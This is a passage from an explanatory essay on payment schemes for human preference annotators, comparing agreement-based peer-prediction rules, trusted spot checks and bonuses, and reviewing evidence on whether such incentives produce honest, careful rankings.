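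Even so, 24% of these women would have averaged zero or less for rankings that were presumably honest. Chance explains part of this, because with an average payment of 0.137 and only 100 draws each, about one person in six would fall below zero even if they all had equally typical tastes. Unusual tastes probably explain the rest. The test applied the rule to existing answers and paid nobody, so it doesn't show how people would have answered if the rule had determined their pay.

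### Agreement can work if nobody can predict the majority

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to the simpler idea of paying for agreement. Each annotator ranks several items, gaining a point for every pair she orders the same way as a colleague and losing a point for every pair they order differently. The InstructGPT contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, could have worked under this rule.

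The agreement rule avoids the problem of people guessing the majority by assuming that, before reading, they have no reason to expect any particular item to win. Each person's own judgment is then the best guide to their colleagues' judgments. In the example with utilities of 1, 0 and −1, an honest answer matches an honest colleague's 67% of the time, for an average of 0.34 points. That is about the same as under the bonus-penalty rule, but the payments vary less, so a threshold on 100 such comparisons would misclassify about 4% of people instead of 10%. In the paper's simulations, payments under the agreement rule also responded more clearly to the quality of the answers than payments under the other rules tested.

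The paper proves that if her colleagues are honest, an annotator is at least as likely to reach any given payment by answering honestly as by answering dishonestly. Honesty is therefore also best for people who dislike risk or only need to reach some minimum score to be rehired. The result holds even if annotators differ in accuracy, but at least two of them have to judge the same pair. On the sushi data, which may not satisfy the paper's assumptions, honesty didn't have this advantage at every payment level, though the real rankings still earned more than random ones. When the researchers scrambled one person's ranking step by step, their average payment fell.

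Annotators could still collude by agreeing on a fixed ranking, such as the order in which the answers appear. The paper suggests shuffling and rephrasing the answers separately for each person, which makes such agreements useless. But it acknowledges that the rule would work less well if people could coordinate on something other than quality.

### When everyone picks the longer answer

If all annotators pick the longer answer, for instance, they never contradict one another. In the three-answer example, with lengths unrelated to quality, they would earn an average of 0.67 points per comparison under the bonus-penalty rule and 1 point under the agreement rule. Honest readers would earn about 0.33 under either rule. The shortcut pays two to three times as much and takes almost no time. A lone honest reader among annotators using it would earn nothing on average, so nobody has a reason to start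 reading.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. If people can see an item's quality with effort and some irrelevant feature without effort, no payment rule based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty pays best. Chen, Feng and Yu's proof doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that an annotator learns only which answer she prefers in each pair.

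Gao and colleagues propose a simpler scheme in which a trusted evaluator checks a random sample of answers. People are paid for agreeing with the evaluator on the checked answers and receive a fixed amount for the rest. Answering honestly is then worthwhile whatever the other annotators do. They prove that this scheme requires fewer checks than combining checks with any of the peer-prediction rules they considered. An earlier study they cite used such a system for three years in a large class where students graded one another's work, and reported that it worked well.

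Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that Gao and colleagues' result depends on its assumptions. Gao and colleagues let people choose only between high and low effort. A company can also motivate people with very few checks if it punishes failures harshly, but it usually can't fine its workers. In earlier simulations where effort varied continuously and people competed for non-negative prizes, some peer-prediction rules motivated effort about as well as checking 20% of the answers.

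This reply weakens the claim that checks are always better, but it doesn't answer the objection about length. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators truthfully report whatever they observe, so the annotators can't agree to report length instead. In a different reply, Kong and colleagues show that, for questions with two possible answers, a designer can adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. But their annotators also observe only one thing, and much of the analysis assumes that one answer is more common than the other, which isn't true of left and right clicks on shuffled pairs.

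When trusted checks are applied to preferences, they pay annotators to predict the evaluator's taste, which defeats the purpose if the company wants to know the annotators' own preferences.

### A small bonus against a larger stake

These schemes protect much less against strategic answers than against lazy ones. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) explains that peer prediction assumes people care about their reports only because of the payment. That assumption excludes someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers.

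If a point is worth $1.22 under the bonus-penalty rule, an annotator loses about 80 cents on average by reversing an honest answer. An annotator who gains more than that from a false vote will still cast it. Planted questions don't prevent this, because she can answer them correctly and lie only when a comparison involves the chatbot she wants to promote. On a public ranking, most voters are unpaid, so the website has no payment to withhold.

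### Do bonuses improve answers in practice?

Larger payments don't reliably produce better work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) repeated its experiments on human raters with an added bonus for accuracy. The bonus didn't raise overall accuracy, whether or not raters had help from an AI assistant. It may have helped on harder examples, but the evidence was borderline. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing such payments, also warns that a large bonus alone may not improve quality, and recommends small trials first. According to *Counting on Consensus*, bonuses can help, but how much depends on how hard the task is and whether people know what counts as a good answer. Preference comparisons are often hard and often lack a clear standard for a good answer.

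The evidence on peer prediction is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk in which people repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than people who received a flat payment. Gao and colleagues cite three other studies in which people mostly reported truthfully.

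The 2014 result may be too pessimistic a guide to annotation. Kong and colleagues note that the task took almost no effort, since people only had to report a signal they were given, and that nobody told them honesty was also an equilibrium. Flat pay works well when honesty takes no effort, but reading two long answers takes time. A better test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would randomly assign preference annotators to flat pay, planted questions or peer prediction, and measure all three groups on comparisons that don't affect their pay.
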